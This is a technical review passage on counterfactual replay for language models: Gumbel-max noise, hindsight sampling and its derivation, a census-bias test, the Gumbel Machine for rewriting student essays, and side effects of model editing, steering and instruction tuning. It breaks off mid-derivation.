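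Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies into models that generate one character at a time. But the known conversion methods are approximate, which could change how well the models perform.

### When a word is added or dropped

The noise is tied to a position in the text rather than to a word or an idea. If the changed model adds or drops a token, all the later noise meets a different context. In this invented example, treat each word as one token:

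| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The | museum | is | in | central | Paris |
| Replay | The | museum | is | located | in | Paris |

The edit makes the model write "located" at position 4. At position 5, the noise still favours "central", but "in" is almost certain after "is located", so the model picks "in". At position 6, "central" would now fit, but the noise there favours "Paris". The replay therefore loses "central", although the edit did not target that word.

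The no-change check can't reveal this, because the positions always line up when nothing has changed. The sign is a replay that follows the original closely until the first added or dropped token, then differs from it about as much as a fresh sample would. Edit distance doesn't isolate the problem either, because it counts an added word as a single insertion even though that word may have changed everything after it.

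The difficulty is smaller if someone changes the text at a known place. In another variant of the Lyra story, Chatzi and colleagues deleted the word "trusty" from the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story stayed the same almost to the end, where Lyra was "lost at sea" instead of haunted by the what-ifs. If the deletion had shifted all the noise by one position, the two versions would be very unlikely to agree so closely. Their equations allow the altered opening to have any length, and the noise resumes with the first regenerated token.

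With a changed model, there is no such known place, because the model may add or drop words anywhere. A program could skip or reinsert noise to realign the texts, but that would change the assumption about what stays fixed and could produce a different counterfactual text.

### A census of fictional people

Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They asked each model for census records of 50 fictional people, three times with different seeds. The models didn't return exactly 50 people each time, and removing those with an income of zero left 114 people from Llama and 158 from Ministral. Each record listed age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order.

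The group then changed a person's sex or race and replayed the rest of the record. It measured the total effect of sex on income by regenerating every entry after sex, so that a woman who became a man could also get a different occupation. It measured the direct effect by keeping the entries between sex and income and regenerating only from income onwards.

In Llama's records, most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men. This was true of both effects, but the total effect varied more from person to person. Median income in the original records was the same for men and women, so comparing medians would not have revealed this pattern.

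For each racial group in Ministral's records, a change to at least one other race would have significantly changed the members' education. American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders would have had more education as members of any other group, while Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would also have shifted from science and technology towards the humanities. Llama gave similar results for race.

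One could find the average effects without replay by changing each person's sex and generating many fresh versions of the record. This would also reveal an average difference that the original medians hide. Replay is needed to say which people's incomes would have changed. The samples are small, particularly when divided by race, and the group excluded people for whom the models produced incomplete records after a change.

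These results describe how the models generate records, not how sex or race affects people's lives. The people are invented, and each entry can influence only later ones. Education comes last, so the model generates a degree to fit the job and income already in the record, whereas in real life education usually comes first. A sociologist measuring the direct effect of sex on income would normally compare men and women with the same education. The direct effect in this test doesn't hold education fixed, because the model generates income before education.

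## Inferring the random draws when only the text survives

Most texts reach a researcher without a saved seed or generator state. If a user complains about a harmful answer, for example, the complaint usually contains only the answer. We can't recover the draws behind such a text, because many draws would have led to the same words. But the words rule out many others, and we can sample from those that remain. Ravfogel and colleagues call this hindsight sampling and define the counterfactual as the distribution of texts that the changed model produces from draws sampled this way.

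### How far a token restricts its noise

Take the model that picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose we know only that it picked A. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the noise comes from three draws between 0 and 1, which we can picture as a point in a cube. Dinh (2016), in *gumbel max*, shows that the points leading to a token fill a region whose volume equals the token's probability, and that observing the token leaves all points in its region equally likely. The region for A is half the cube:

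$$u_B \le u_A^{0.3/0.5}, \qquad u_C \le u_A^{0.2/0.5}$$

If A's draw was 0.7, for instance, B's could have been anything up to 0.81 and C's anything up to 0.87. A's own draw was probably high, with a median of 0.71 compared with 0.5 for an ordinary draw.

After the conversion to Gumbel noise, the inferred noise for an observed token with probability $p$ is an ordinary Gumbel draw plus $\ln(1/p)$. For a token with probability 0.999, this adds almost nothing, because nearly any noise would have produced that token. For a token with probability 0.001, it adds 6.9. Unlikely tokens therefore restrict the noise far more than likely ones. For a whole text, the share of noise values that produce it equals the text's probability, so about one in a thousand noise values would produce a given text of ten tokens with probability 0.5 each.

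### The procedure

Oberst and Sontag mention a simple way to sample the remaining noise, which is to keep drawing fresh noise until it produces the observed outcome. On average this takes two attempts for A and 10,000 for a token with probability 1 in 10,000, and each attempt draws a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Hindsight sampling draws from the same distribution in one attempt.

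1. Run the original model on the prompt and the finished text to get the logits $\ell_v$ at every position.
2. At each position, draw the observed token's total $M$ from a Gumbel distribution centred at $\ln \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$, which means ordinary Gumbel noise plus that number.
3. Draw a total $y_v$ for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred at $\ell_v$, but only from the part below $M$.
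4. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The result is the noise.
5. Run the changed model with this noise. If its text runs past the end of the original, use fresh noise from there on.

Step 3 needs a way to draw from part of a distribution. Vieira, in *Generating truncated random variates*, describes a general method, which Ravfogel and colleagues use. If $F$ is the distribution function and $V$ is a draw between 0 and 1, then $F^{-1}(V \cdot F(M))$ has the right distribution below $M$. For the Gumbel distribution this works out as

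$$y_v = -\ln\left(e^{-M} - e^{-\ell_v}\ln V\right)$$

Since $\ln V$ is negative, the bracket is larger than $e^{-M}$, so $y_v$ is always below $M$.

We can infer the noise at all positions in parallel. The text fixes the logits at each position, and the noise there depends only on those logits and the observed token. A single pass through the network therefore provides everything needed for the first four steps.

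Step 5 depends on how the original text ended. Ravfogel and colleagues use fresh noise from the first position after the text. That is correct if a length limit cut the text off, as often happens with their limit of 25 tokens. But if the model ended the text by picking the end-of-text token, that choice is also an observation, and the noise at that position should make the original model pick that token again. Otherwise, a replay with no change to the model could continue past the original ending, and would do so 40% of the time if the end token had a probability of 60%.

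### Why it works

The proof that Ravfogel and colleagues give goes back to Dinh's question of how to infer the noise from the choice. Maddison, in *Gumbel Machinery*, answers it by rearranging one formula. Let $f_j$ be the density of token $j$'s total and $F_j(m) = \exp(-e^{\ell_j - m})$ the probability that this total is below $m$. The joint density of token $i$ winning with total $m$ while the others have totals $y_j$ below $m$ is

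$$f_i(m)\prod_{j \ne i} f_j(y_j)$$

Now multiply and divide by $F_j(m)$ for every other token:

$$\Big[f_i(m)\prod_{j \ne i} F_j(m)\Big]\prod_{j \ne i}\frac{f_j(y_j)}{F_j(m)}$$

Multiplying the exponentials in the square bracket adds their exponents. With $Z = \sum_v e^{\ell_v}$, the bracket becomes

$$e^{\ell_i - m}\exp(-Ze^{-m}) = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{Z}\cdot Ze^{-m}\exp(-Ze^{-m})$$

The factor $e^{\ell_i}/Z$ is the softmax probability that $i$ wins. Conditioning on $i$ having won means dividing by this probability, so the factor cancels. The rest of the bracket, $Ze^{-m}\exp(-Ze^{-m})$, is the density of a Gumbel distribution centred at $\ln Z$, as in step 2. The ratios $f_j(y_j)/F_j(m)$ are the densities of the other totals, cut off at $m$, as in step 3.

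The winning total, logit plus noise, has the same distribution whichever token won. A rare token has a lower logit than a common one, so it must have had higher noise to reach the same total.

### Two draws for the same token

The logits are again the logarithms of the probabilities, so $\ln Z = 0$ and A's total is a standard Gumbel draw. Suppose step 2 gives A a total of 0.5, and step 3 gives B a total of −0.4 and C a total of −1.0. The edit changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

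| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the original model | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Logit in the original model | −0.693 | −1.204 | −1.609 |
| Noise | 1.193 | 0.804 | 0.609 |
| Total in the changed model | −0.011 | 0.111 | −1.000 |

The changed model picks B. But the same observation is also consistent with totals of 1.5, 0.2 and −0.5, which imply noise values of 2.193, 1.404 and 1.109. With that noise, the changed model's totals are 0.989, 0.711 and −0.5, so it still picks A.

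The two cases differ in how far A was ahead. The edit lowers A's logit by 0.51 and raises B's by the same amount, so B overtakes A if A's lead was less than 1.02. The lead was 0.9 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, but the text does not show it. Over many repetitions, A stays 60% of the time, as the agreement formula predicts.

### How many draws a claim about one text needs

A researcher who infers the noise once and gets B would be wrong to report that the edit would have turned this A into B. The most likely outcome is that A stays, but a single draw gives a different result 40% of the time.

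Ravfogel and colleagues draw one counterfactual per text, which is enough to estimate averages over many texts. If 60 out of 100 texts stay the same, the average chance of that is roughly 60%. But each text may have had a 60% chance of staying the same, or 60 texts may have been certain to stay the same and the other 40 certain to change. To tell these cases apart, we need several draws for each text.

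Oberst and Sontag drew five counterfactual histories per patient in their simulation of sepsis care and classified each patient by the most common outcome. They describe the number as illustrative and note that standard methods can be used to determine how many draws a given precision requires. Five draws give only a rough estimate. One of their simulated patients died, and all five counterfactual histories ended in discharge from hospital. Even if the chance of discharge were only 55%, all five would end that way about 5% of the time. In the example with A, which has a probability of 60%, five draws give A a majority only 68% of the time. The margin of error on that 60% is about 10 percentage points with 100 draws and about 5 with 400.

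Whether a text would have changed at all is a question we can answer without sampling. If the observed token has probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ in the two models, dividing the agreement formula by $p_i$ gives the chance that it stays:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sum_v \max\left(p_v,\; q_v\,\dfrac{p_i}{q_i}\right)}$$

Until the first difference, both models have the same preceding text, and the noise at each position is independent given that text. The chance that the whole text stays the same is therefore the product of $s$ over all positions, including the end token if there was one. Computing it takes one pass through each model. For example, if 24 tokens each have a 99% chance of staying the same and one has a 60% chance, the whole text stays the same 47% of the time. We still need repeated draws to find out what the changed texts would have been.

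### What one has to know about the original run

Hindsight sampling requires the original model's logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. Anyone with the weights can compute them, but an online service that returns only text, or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, doesn't provide enough information. If a company has deleted an old version of a model, no one can compute counterfactuals for that version's past outputs unless someone saved the logits or the noise.

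We also need the exact prompt, including any hidden instructions a developer placed before the user's message. A word that is nearly certain under one prompt may be unlikely under another, so the inferred noise differs. We need the original division into tokens too, because the same text can often be split in more than one way.

The decoding settings can matter as much as the prompt. Suppose the original model had actually run at a temperature of 0.5. Its probabilities for A, B and C would have been 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the edit would have changed them to 0.24, 0.66 and 0.11. An observed A would then remain A only 36% of the time, not 60%. We also need to know any top-k or top-p cut-offs. A token that the cut-off excluded could not have been chosen whatever its noise was, so its noise keeps the ordinary Gumbel distribution.

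A replay on the unchanged model can expose a wrong setting if the draws were recorded, but not if they were inferred. Because Steps 2 and 3 choose the noise to make the model select the observed tokens, a replay on the assumed model returns the original text even if the assumed prompt or temperature is wrong. The replay returns different text only if the code has a mistake.

Some errors can still be detected from the text. If the assumed settings give an observed token a probability of zero, those settings must be wrong. One can also average $\ln(1/p)$ over the tokens of the text and compare the result with the average for text the model generates itself. For the three-token model, that long-run average is 1.03. A large gap over a long text suggests a wrong prompt, wrong settings or a different author, but a close match doesn't prove that the assumptions are all right.

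If several prompts or settings are plausible, one can repeat the inference for each and see how much the answer varies. Sinnott and colleagues do something similar for statistical models whose probabilities are estimates. They draw many possible versions of the fitted model, infer the noise separately for each, and average the results. They take the probabilities before and after the change from the same version, since drawing them separately would make outcomes appear to change even when nothing had.

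### Text that the model did not write

The procedure also runs on text written by a person, such as a letter or a newspaper article. Any token with a nonzero probability can be chosen if its noise is high enough, so we can always find noise that would have led the model to produce the text. But the writer didn't draw tokens from the model's probabilities. The inferred noise belongs to an imagined history in which the model wrote the text, so the replay shows how that history would have changed, not what the writer would have written.

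McNichols and colleagues acknowledge this in *Gumbel Machine*, which applies the method to student writing. They note that students plan, revise and go back to earlier sentences, while the model produces one token after another. They also observe that an ordinary language model finds many students' sentences improbable, partly because of their mistakes. The inferred noise then mostly measures how far the student's writing differs from the model's. Training the model on student texts makes it a better but still imperfect stand-in for the process that produced the writing.

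A single case can involve both recorded and inferred noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a language model that issues commands to an outside system and then reports on the results. The program has a record of the noise behind the commands and the report, because the language model generated both. The outside system produced the response, so the method simulates that system with a second model and infers the noise behind the response from what happened.

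### How the Gumbel Machine uses inferred noise

The Gumbel Machine changes the prompt rather than the model. The new prompt contains a marking rubric, the student's text and a target score for one criterion, such as organization, along with an instruction to rewrite the text so that it earns this score but stays close to the original.

A setting called $\beta$ controls how strongly the noise affects the result:

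$$T = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + \beta\, g_v)$$

where $g_v$ is the inferred noise. Higher values keep the new text closer to the student's. Dividing everything in the bracket by $\beta$ doesn't change which token wins, so this is the same as replaying at a temperature of $\beta$. In the main comparisons, $\beta$ was 0.1 for one set of texts and 0.05 for the other, both close to greedy decoding, although the program had inferred the noise at a temperature of 1.

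This breaks the link between the original and its counterfactual. Suppose our three-token model picked C. If we infer the noise exactly and replay it with $\beta = 0.1$, changing nothing else, the model picks C again in only about one of every 2,000 replays and picks A in nearly all the others. Under the definition Ravfogel and colleagues use, it would have to pick C every time.

McNichols and colleagues also infer the noise in a different way, which avoids computing the sum of exponentials $Z$. They draw the observed token's noise from an ordinary Gumbel distribution, restricted to values that lift its total above the highest logit in the vocabulary:

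$$g_i > \ell_{\max} - \ell_i$$

They then draw the other tokens' totals below the observed token's, as in step 3, so at $\beta = 1$ a replay without a change returns the original text. But the noise doesn't have the right distribution.

When A is the observed token, it can have won with negative noise if the draws for B and C were low enough. Under the exact distribution this happens with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, but the shortcut excludes it by requiring A's noise to be above zero. The effect on the answer is small here. At $\beta = 1$, the shortcut gives A, B and C counterfactual probabilities of 0.612, 0.319 and 0.068, compared with the exact 0.600, 0.333 and 0.067.

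The error can be much larger when many tokens are plausible. Suppose 20 tokens have a probability of 5% each, and a change halves the observed token's probability and spreads the difference evenly over the others. The exact method keeps the observed token 50% of the time, but the shortcut keeps it only 7.5% of the time. Because the observed token was chosen from 20 equally likely tokens, it has the largest of 20 noise values, typically about 3.4. The shortcut treats that value as a single ordinary draw that happened to be positive, typically about 1, so the other tokens are much closer behind and overtake it easily.

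The shortcut also saves little computation, because $Z$ is a sum over logits that the network has already computed. The shortcut is harmless if the aim is only to keep two texts similar, since one can adjust $\beta$ until the results look right. But its outputs are not samples from the counterfactual distribution, even if we accept the model as a stand-in for the student.

### How well it preserves student writing

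McNichols and colleagues tested the Gumbel Machine on summaries by American schoolchildren and on essays by university students learning English. They measured similarity as one minus the length-adjusted edit distance between the texts. They measured validity as the agreement between the requested score and the score from a language-model judge, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the same scale, agreement between the judge and human graders was about 0.6, close to the 0.64 agreement between human graders of the summaries.

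The group first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate student texts, then to prefer texts with the requested score over those with other scores. The table compares the full system with its parts and with three ways of prompting the untrained model.

| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for minimal edits | 0.314 | 0.183 | 0.305 | 0.188 |
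| The same prompt with scored examples | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.330 | 0.264 |
| Prompt to find and replace weak phrases | 0.498 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.325 |
| Noise without training | 0.560 | 0.168 | 0.402 | 0.148 |
| Training without noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| Gumbel Machine (both) | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

The Gumbel Machine has higher validity than all three prompting methods because of its training. Adding the noise to the trained model lowers validity slightly on summaries and by a third on essays. It also makes the outputs more similar to the originals, with similarity rising modestly on summaries and more than doubling on essays. After only the first stage of training, the noise kept the summaries so similar to the originals (0.795) that validity fell to about zero.

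A larger model can reach a similar balance between similarity and validity through prompting. On essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the find-and-replace prompt scored 0.477 for similarity and 0.405 for validity, almost the same as the Gumbel Machine's scores. On summaries, the Gumbel Machine beat Sonnet with scored examples on both measures (0.359 and 0.604).

Much of the similarity also depends on having the student's text in the prompt. In a test with the untrained model and $\beta = 1$, removing that text both when inferring and when reusing the noise cut similarity from 0.612 to 0.331, about the same as the minimal-edit prompt achieved without replay. Noise tied to positions seems to preserve little of a text once the new version adds or drops a word, unless the prompt steers the model back towards the original.

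The group also hired four people with experience teaching English in the United States. Each compared 50 pairs of rewritten summaries, one from the Gumbel Machine and one from the minimal-edit prompt, without knowing which was which. Both versions aimed for the top score, and the judge rated them about equally. The Gumbel Machine's version was closer to the student's text in 64 of the 200 comparisons, the minimal-edit version was closer in 39, and 97 were ties. The difference is statistically significant, but neither method stayed very close to the student's text. On a scale where 1 means no similarity and 2 means slight similarity, the Gumbel Machine averaged 1.77 and the minimal-edit prompt 1.67.

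The teachers found the Gumbel Machine's version more useful in 88 comparisons and the minimal edit more useful in 78, which is not a significant difference. In the 64 comparisons where they found the Gumbel Machine's version more similar, they found it more useful 47 times and less useful 16 times. McNichols and colleagues conclude that similarity is important for useful feedback. That may be right, but a teacher who simply likes one version may rate it higher on both questions. In the other 136 comparisons, the teachers found the minimal edit more useful 62 times and the Gumbel Machine's version 41 times.

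## What replay showed about edited, steered and fine-tuned models

Ravfogel and colleagues used hindsight sampling to test how precise the common methods of changing a model are. An edit that makes a model place the Louvre in Rome should not change a sentence about a moth. If the edited model turns the same noise into a different sentence about the moth, the difference is a side effect of the edit.

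### The test on unrelated text

The group used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT2-XL, changing the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome and the habitat of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also tried MEMIT on Llama 3 8B but could not get the edits to work.

It used a method called MiMiC to steer both models towards writing about women. MiMiC transforms the activations in one layer so that biographies of men have the same average and spread there as biographies of women. For honesty steering, it used an existing version of Llama 3 8B whose activations other researchers had shifted towards truthful answers. For instruction tuning, it compared Llama 3 8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

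To look for side effects, the group took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, such as "Naarda plenirena is a species". The original model continued each opening for up to 25 tokens, sampling from its full distribution. The group inferred the noise once per text and replayed it through the changed model. It compared the original and replayed texts by normalised edit distance, where 0 means the texts are identical and 1 means they have nothing in common.

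The median distance was 10–15% for both MEMIT edits, the lowest of all the methods. The published paper shows the other methods only in a chart, but an earlier version gives figures for all of them on two other measures. One is the share of the original text that comes before the first difference. The other is similarity in meaning, computed by a separate language model, with a maximum of 1.

| Change | Original model | Median share before the first difference | Similarity in meaning |
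|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Louvre | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.986 |
| MEMIT, koalas | GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.976 |
| Gender steering | GPT2-XL | about 30% | 0.863 |
| Gender steering | Llama 3 8B | about 30% | 0.867 |
| Honesty steering | Llama 3 8B | about 30% | 0.873 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B | about 24% | 0.870 |

These older figures may overstate the side effects, because the earlier version gives the wrong formula for inferring the noise. It draws the observed token's noise from an ordinary Gumbel distribution, which makes the token's margin over the other tokens too small, so a slight change to the model can change which token is chosen. In the three-token example, an observed A would remain A after the edit only 43% of the time under this formula, instead of 60%.

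The published version has the correct formula. Ravfogel and colleagues also softened their verdict on MEMIT in that version, from "considerable" to "some" side effects, but in the abstract they still attribute "considerable undesired side effects" to common methods in general.

### What the changed texts look like

The group printed five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each changed model. For each MEMIT edit, the two texts are identical in four of the five pairs. That share is higher than the median suggests, since a median above zero means that at least half of the texts changed, but five pairs are a small sample.

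The Louvre edit changed only a sentence about a film, giving the cast different names. The koala edit changed only the sentence about *Naarda plenirena*, which lives in Mexico and Central America in the original and in Switzerland and northern Italy in the replay. This sentence is loosely related to the edit, since both concern where an animal lives. All 20 pairs from the steered and instruction-tuned models differ.

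In another pair, Llama 3 8B generated a text in which Richard Joseph Grosh was born on October 28, 1935 and directed the US Securities and Exchange Commission. With the same noise, the instruction-tuned model generated one in which his birthday was October 24 and he served in the House of Representatives. Grosh was an academic, so both careers are wrong. Edit distance doesn't show whether a change introduces an error, corrects one or, as here, replaces one error with another.

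Replay also doesn't show whether a change was unwanted. MEMIT is meant to alter one fact, so any difference in an unrelated sentence about a film is an unwanted side effect. But a large distance after instruction tuning may simply mean that the training worked, because it is meant to change how the model writes in general.

### Sentences about the Louvre

A second test used text that the edit should affect. Ravfogel and colleagues prompted the original GPT2-XL with 13 openings, such as "I visited the Louvre as a part of my trip to", and kept the 75 sentences that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. After replay through the edited model, 54.6% of the sentences named Rome instead and 45.4% still named Paris. With 75 sentences, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, and probably more because many sentences share an opening.

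The edited model would probably name Rome more often in fresh samples than in these replays, because the replays reuse noise that tends to favour "Paris". Some of the 45.4% may be due simply to the prompts. Three of the 13 openings already contain the word "Paris", for example "Paris is home to museums such as", and the edited model can't remove a word from its prompt. The group generated these sentences with top-p sampling, so if the replay did not use the same cut-off, some of the changes come from the sampling settings rather than the edit.

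Many of the sentences that moved to Rome changed in other ways too. In one, Bernard le Gendre establishing the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became Pope Hadrian establishing it in Rome in 1108. In another, a trip to Paris became a trip to Rome, and the next 17 words, about the beauty of the building, stayed the same. The original then continues with a complaint about sore eyes, while the replay begins to describe what the building is made of. One sentence about koalas includes Uluru, which is in Australia, in a list of places in New Zealand where koalas live.

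### How one changed token spreads

Once a replay contains a different token, later tokens can change even where the edit has no direct effect. Suppose an edit leaves each token unchanged with probability 0.97 when the preceding text is the same. Then only $0.97^{25} \approx 47\%$ of 25-token texts stay identical. The median text first changes at token 23, so at most its last three tokens differ, or 12% of the text. MEMIT's 10–15% is therefore about what we would expect from an edit that directly changes 3% of tokens.

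The 10–15% figure depends on the 25-token limit as well as on the edit. If the texts were 100 tokens long, the median text would still first change at token 23, but up to 78 of its tokens could then differ, so the same edit would look much worse.

Edit distance also can't distinguish one change from many. An edit that had a 53% chance of changing the fifth token and affected nothing else would leave 47% of texts identical, the same share as the edit that affects every token a little. But because its one change comes early, its median distance could be as high as 84%, compared with 12% for the other edit.

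To separate these cases, we can give both models the original text and compare them at each position, instead of letting the changed model continue from its own words. The agreement formula gives the chance $s_t$ that the token at position $t$ stays the same. The expected number of tokens that the edit changes directly is then

$$\sum_t (1 - s_t)$$

This comes to 0.53 for the edit that affects only the fifth token and 0.75 for the edit that affects all 25. The individual terms also show where changes are likely. If most of the total came from city names, for instance, the Louvre edit would be fairly precise, however much the rest of the text changed afterwards.

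Replay can also test whether a later change follows from an earlier one. For example, one can replace "Paris" with "Rome" in the original sentence about the founding of the Louvre and replay the rest through the unedited model. If Pope Hadrian appears there too, the new founder follows from the word "Rome", but if Bernard le Gendre stays, the model edit must have changed the founder directly.

One of the steered biographies shows why such a test is needed. GPT2-XL originally placed a neuroscientist in Chicago and continued with "She can be reached at". When the model was steered towards biographies of women, the replay placed the neuroscientist in Bern and used "he". The texts had already diverged at the name of the university, and the "he" is in a sentence about a research paper that the original didn't contain, so the change of pronoun doesn't show that the steering worked backwards.

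### Comparing a replay with chance

The distance between an original text and its replay is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart two independent texts would be. One could measure this by having the original model continue each Wikipedia opening twice with fresh draws. If those texts differed by 70%, a replay that differed from the original by 12% would have preserved most of it, while a replay that differed by 65% would have preserved almost nothing. Chatzi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for changed words, but Ravfogel and colleagues do not report one for changed models.

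A baseline seems especially important for instruction tuning, where the median text was the same for 24% of its length. That figure apparently includes the opening, which both models received as their prompt. In the five random pairs, the median share of words before the first difference is 25% if we count the opening and about 5% if we don't. The two models usually diverge within a word or two, as two fresh continuations might. The similarity in meaning, 0.870, also needs a baseline, since two unrelated continuations of one opening may be fairly similar.

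It would also help to replay the Wikipedia texts through a model with a random edit of the same size as MEMIT's. This would show how much of MEMIT's effect comes from the particular fact it changes, rather than from any edit of that size.

### Whether the methods can be ranked

The fairest comparison is between MEMIT and gender steering on GPT2-XL. In the random pairs, both start from the same five original texts. Each MEMIT edit left four of them unchanged, while steering changed all five. The similarity scores show the same pattern, so MEMIT seems to have smaller side effects here, at least at the steering strength tested.

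Comparisons across models are much weaker. The group has no working MEMIT edit of Llama 3 8B and no instruction-tuned GPT2-XL. A model with more concentrated next-token probabilities will usually produce closer replays regardless of how it was changed, so differences between models could look like differences between methods.

Even the results for Llama 3 8B don't all have the same starting point. The honesty-steered model is based on the instruction-tuned version. In the random pairs, honesty and gender steering have the same originals, but instruction tuning has different ones. This suggests that the group measured steering from the instruction-tuned model and instruction tuning from the base model. The ranking of the interventions also depends on the measure, because instruction tuning has the shortest shared beginning but a slightly higher similarity in meaning than gender steering.

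Differences in length also raise the edit distance. The printed replays from the steered Llama models tend to be longer than their originals. In one pair, the original has 22 words and the replay has 38. Even if the replay had begun with all 22 original words, the other 16 would give a word-level edit distance of 42%. Cutting both texts to the same number of tokens would remove this effect.

### Which findings needed pairing

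A replay can differ from the original only if the change altered the model's probabilities. Comparing the original and modified models' probabilities on Wikipedia text would have been enough to show that the methods have side effects, without inferring any noise. Fresh samples could also have shown how often the edited model places the Louvre in Rome.

The same is true of the average effects of gender steering. In the earlier version of the paper, Ravfogel and colleagues replayed 500 biographies with male pronouns through a steered Llama model. Of the replays, 52.2% contained only female pronouns, 23.2% only male pronouns, 16.6% both and 7.6% neither. The group also noticed a shift away from stereotypically male professions. Unpaired samples from the original and steered models could establish whether steering shifts professions on average, and counting the professions would give stronger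 evidence than reading through examples.

Pairing was necessary for claims about existing texts. Without it, the group could not have estimated what share of the sentences naming Paris would have named Rome, or how much of an unrelated sentence an edit would have left unchanged. The examples also suggest side effects that nobody had thought to measure, such as a koala edit moving another species to Switzerland. But each example shows only one of the texts the changed model could have produced.

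### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on models newer than GPT2-XL (2019) and Llama 3 8B (2024). The closest follow-up, *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, again applies MiMiC to GPT2-XL. According to a classifier, replay changed the most likely profession in 40% of 250 biographies. Some of these changes may be the classifier's mistakes, since its accuracy score (F1) was 0.85.

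The follow-up also compared replay with fresh samples from the steered model. Replay made the original profession more likely in only 59% of the biographies, so reusing the noise seems to preserve a person's profession only weakly.

The same work includes a newer model, Llama 3.2 1B, but only with changed prompts. McNichols and colleagues also change the prompt rather than the model. It is therefore unclear how much similar edits would change current models' outputs. These models' probabilities may be less sensitive to a small edit, but their answers are also much longer than 25 tokens. Even if the original and edited models agreed on 99.9% of tokens given the same preceding text, only 14% of 2,000-token answers would stay identical.

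## How far the answer depends on the assumed sampling rule

Nearly all the counterfactual texts described so far come from the Gumbel-max rule. Another rule can give every token the same probability as Gumbel-max does in both models and still produce a different counterfactual text from the same original.

### One observed token, several answers

The main alternative is inverse-CDF sampling, named after the cumulative distribution function. It needs only one random number per token.

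1. Put the vocabulary in a fixed order.
2. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, in that order, each as long as the token's probability.
3. Draw a number evenly between 0 and 1 and pick the token whose interval contains it.

To get a counterfactual, we look up the same number in the changed model's intervals. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the original model picked A. With the order A, B, C, the number was below 0.5. In the changed model, A's interval runs from 0 to 0.3 and B's from 0.3 to 0.8, so the outcome stays A 60% of the time and otherwise becomes B. With the order A, C, B, C's interval runs from 0.3 to 0.5, so the other 40% of cases become C instead of B.

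We could also assume that the two models' draws have nothing to do with each other, and draw the changed model's token independently.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| Inverse-CDF, order A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inverse-CDF, order A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Independent redrawing | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Each model's own outputs have the same distribution under all four rules, so no number of samples can show which row is right. The order of a vocabulary is also arbitrary, so renumbering the tokens could switch the answer from B to C without changing the model's behaviour.

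Oberst and Sontag give an example in which listing the same outcomes in two different orders gives contradictory answers, each with certainty. Four outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, which a change turns into 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Under the original probabilities, the second outcome occurred. Under the change, the outcome would certainly have been the third if the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, and the fourth if the order is 1, 2, 4, 3. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the outcome remains the second 77% of the time and becomes the fourth 23% of the time.

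Predicting averages correctly doesn't confirm a sampling rule either. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) used simulated histories from one policy in a grid world to predict the average reward of another. The predictions made with the Gumbel-max rule came close to the true average. This average is an interventional quantity, so any rule that reproduces the model's probabilities would also predict it accurately given enough histories.

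Chatzi and colleagues compared inverse-CDF and Gumbel-max sampling on Llama 3 8B-Instruct by replacing a random token in an answer and regenerating the rest. Inverse-CDF replays were closer to the original answers than fresh samples were, but not as close as Gumbel-max replays.

One likely reason is that changing one token's probability moves the intervals of other tokens. Suppose 100 tokens have a probability of 1% each, and a change raises the first to 2% and lowers the last to zero. Each interval in between moves up by its own length, so 99% of outputs change to the previous token in the order. Under the Gumbel-max rule, 98% of outputs stay the same. Real models usually put most of the probability on a few tokens, in which case a small shift changes the output only if the random number lies near a boundary.

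The experiment is good evidence that the Gumbel-max rule preserves more of a text. It can't show which rule's counterfactuals are correct, because a rule could preserve more of the text than the actual sampler would have.

### Why researchers choose the Gumbel-max rule

The usual defence is counterfactual stability, which lets another token replace the observed one only if the change multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the observed token's. Inverse-CDF sampling can violate this condition, as it does with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 in Oberst and Sontag's example.

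Ravfogel and colleagues also appeal to their theorem that, with more than two tokens, a sampler that adds independent noise to each logit matches softmax only if the noise is Gumbel. Their proof uses a 1977 result by John Yellott, which connects Thurstone's model of choice with the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Softmax satisfies this axiom because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on their own logits.

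The theorem requires the same noise distribution to work for more than one set of logits. If all tokens had equal logits, for instance, independent noise from any continuous distribution would give the correct equal probabilities.

For counterfactuals, we can even drop the assumption that the noise values are independent of each other. Token $i$ wins if, for every other token $j$, the noise difference $G_j - G_i$ is smaller than the logit difference $\ell_i - \ell_j$. Softmax fixes the probability of this:

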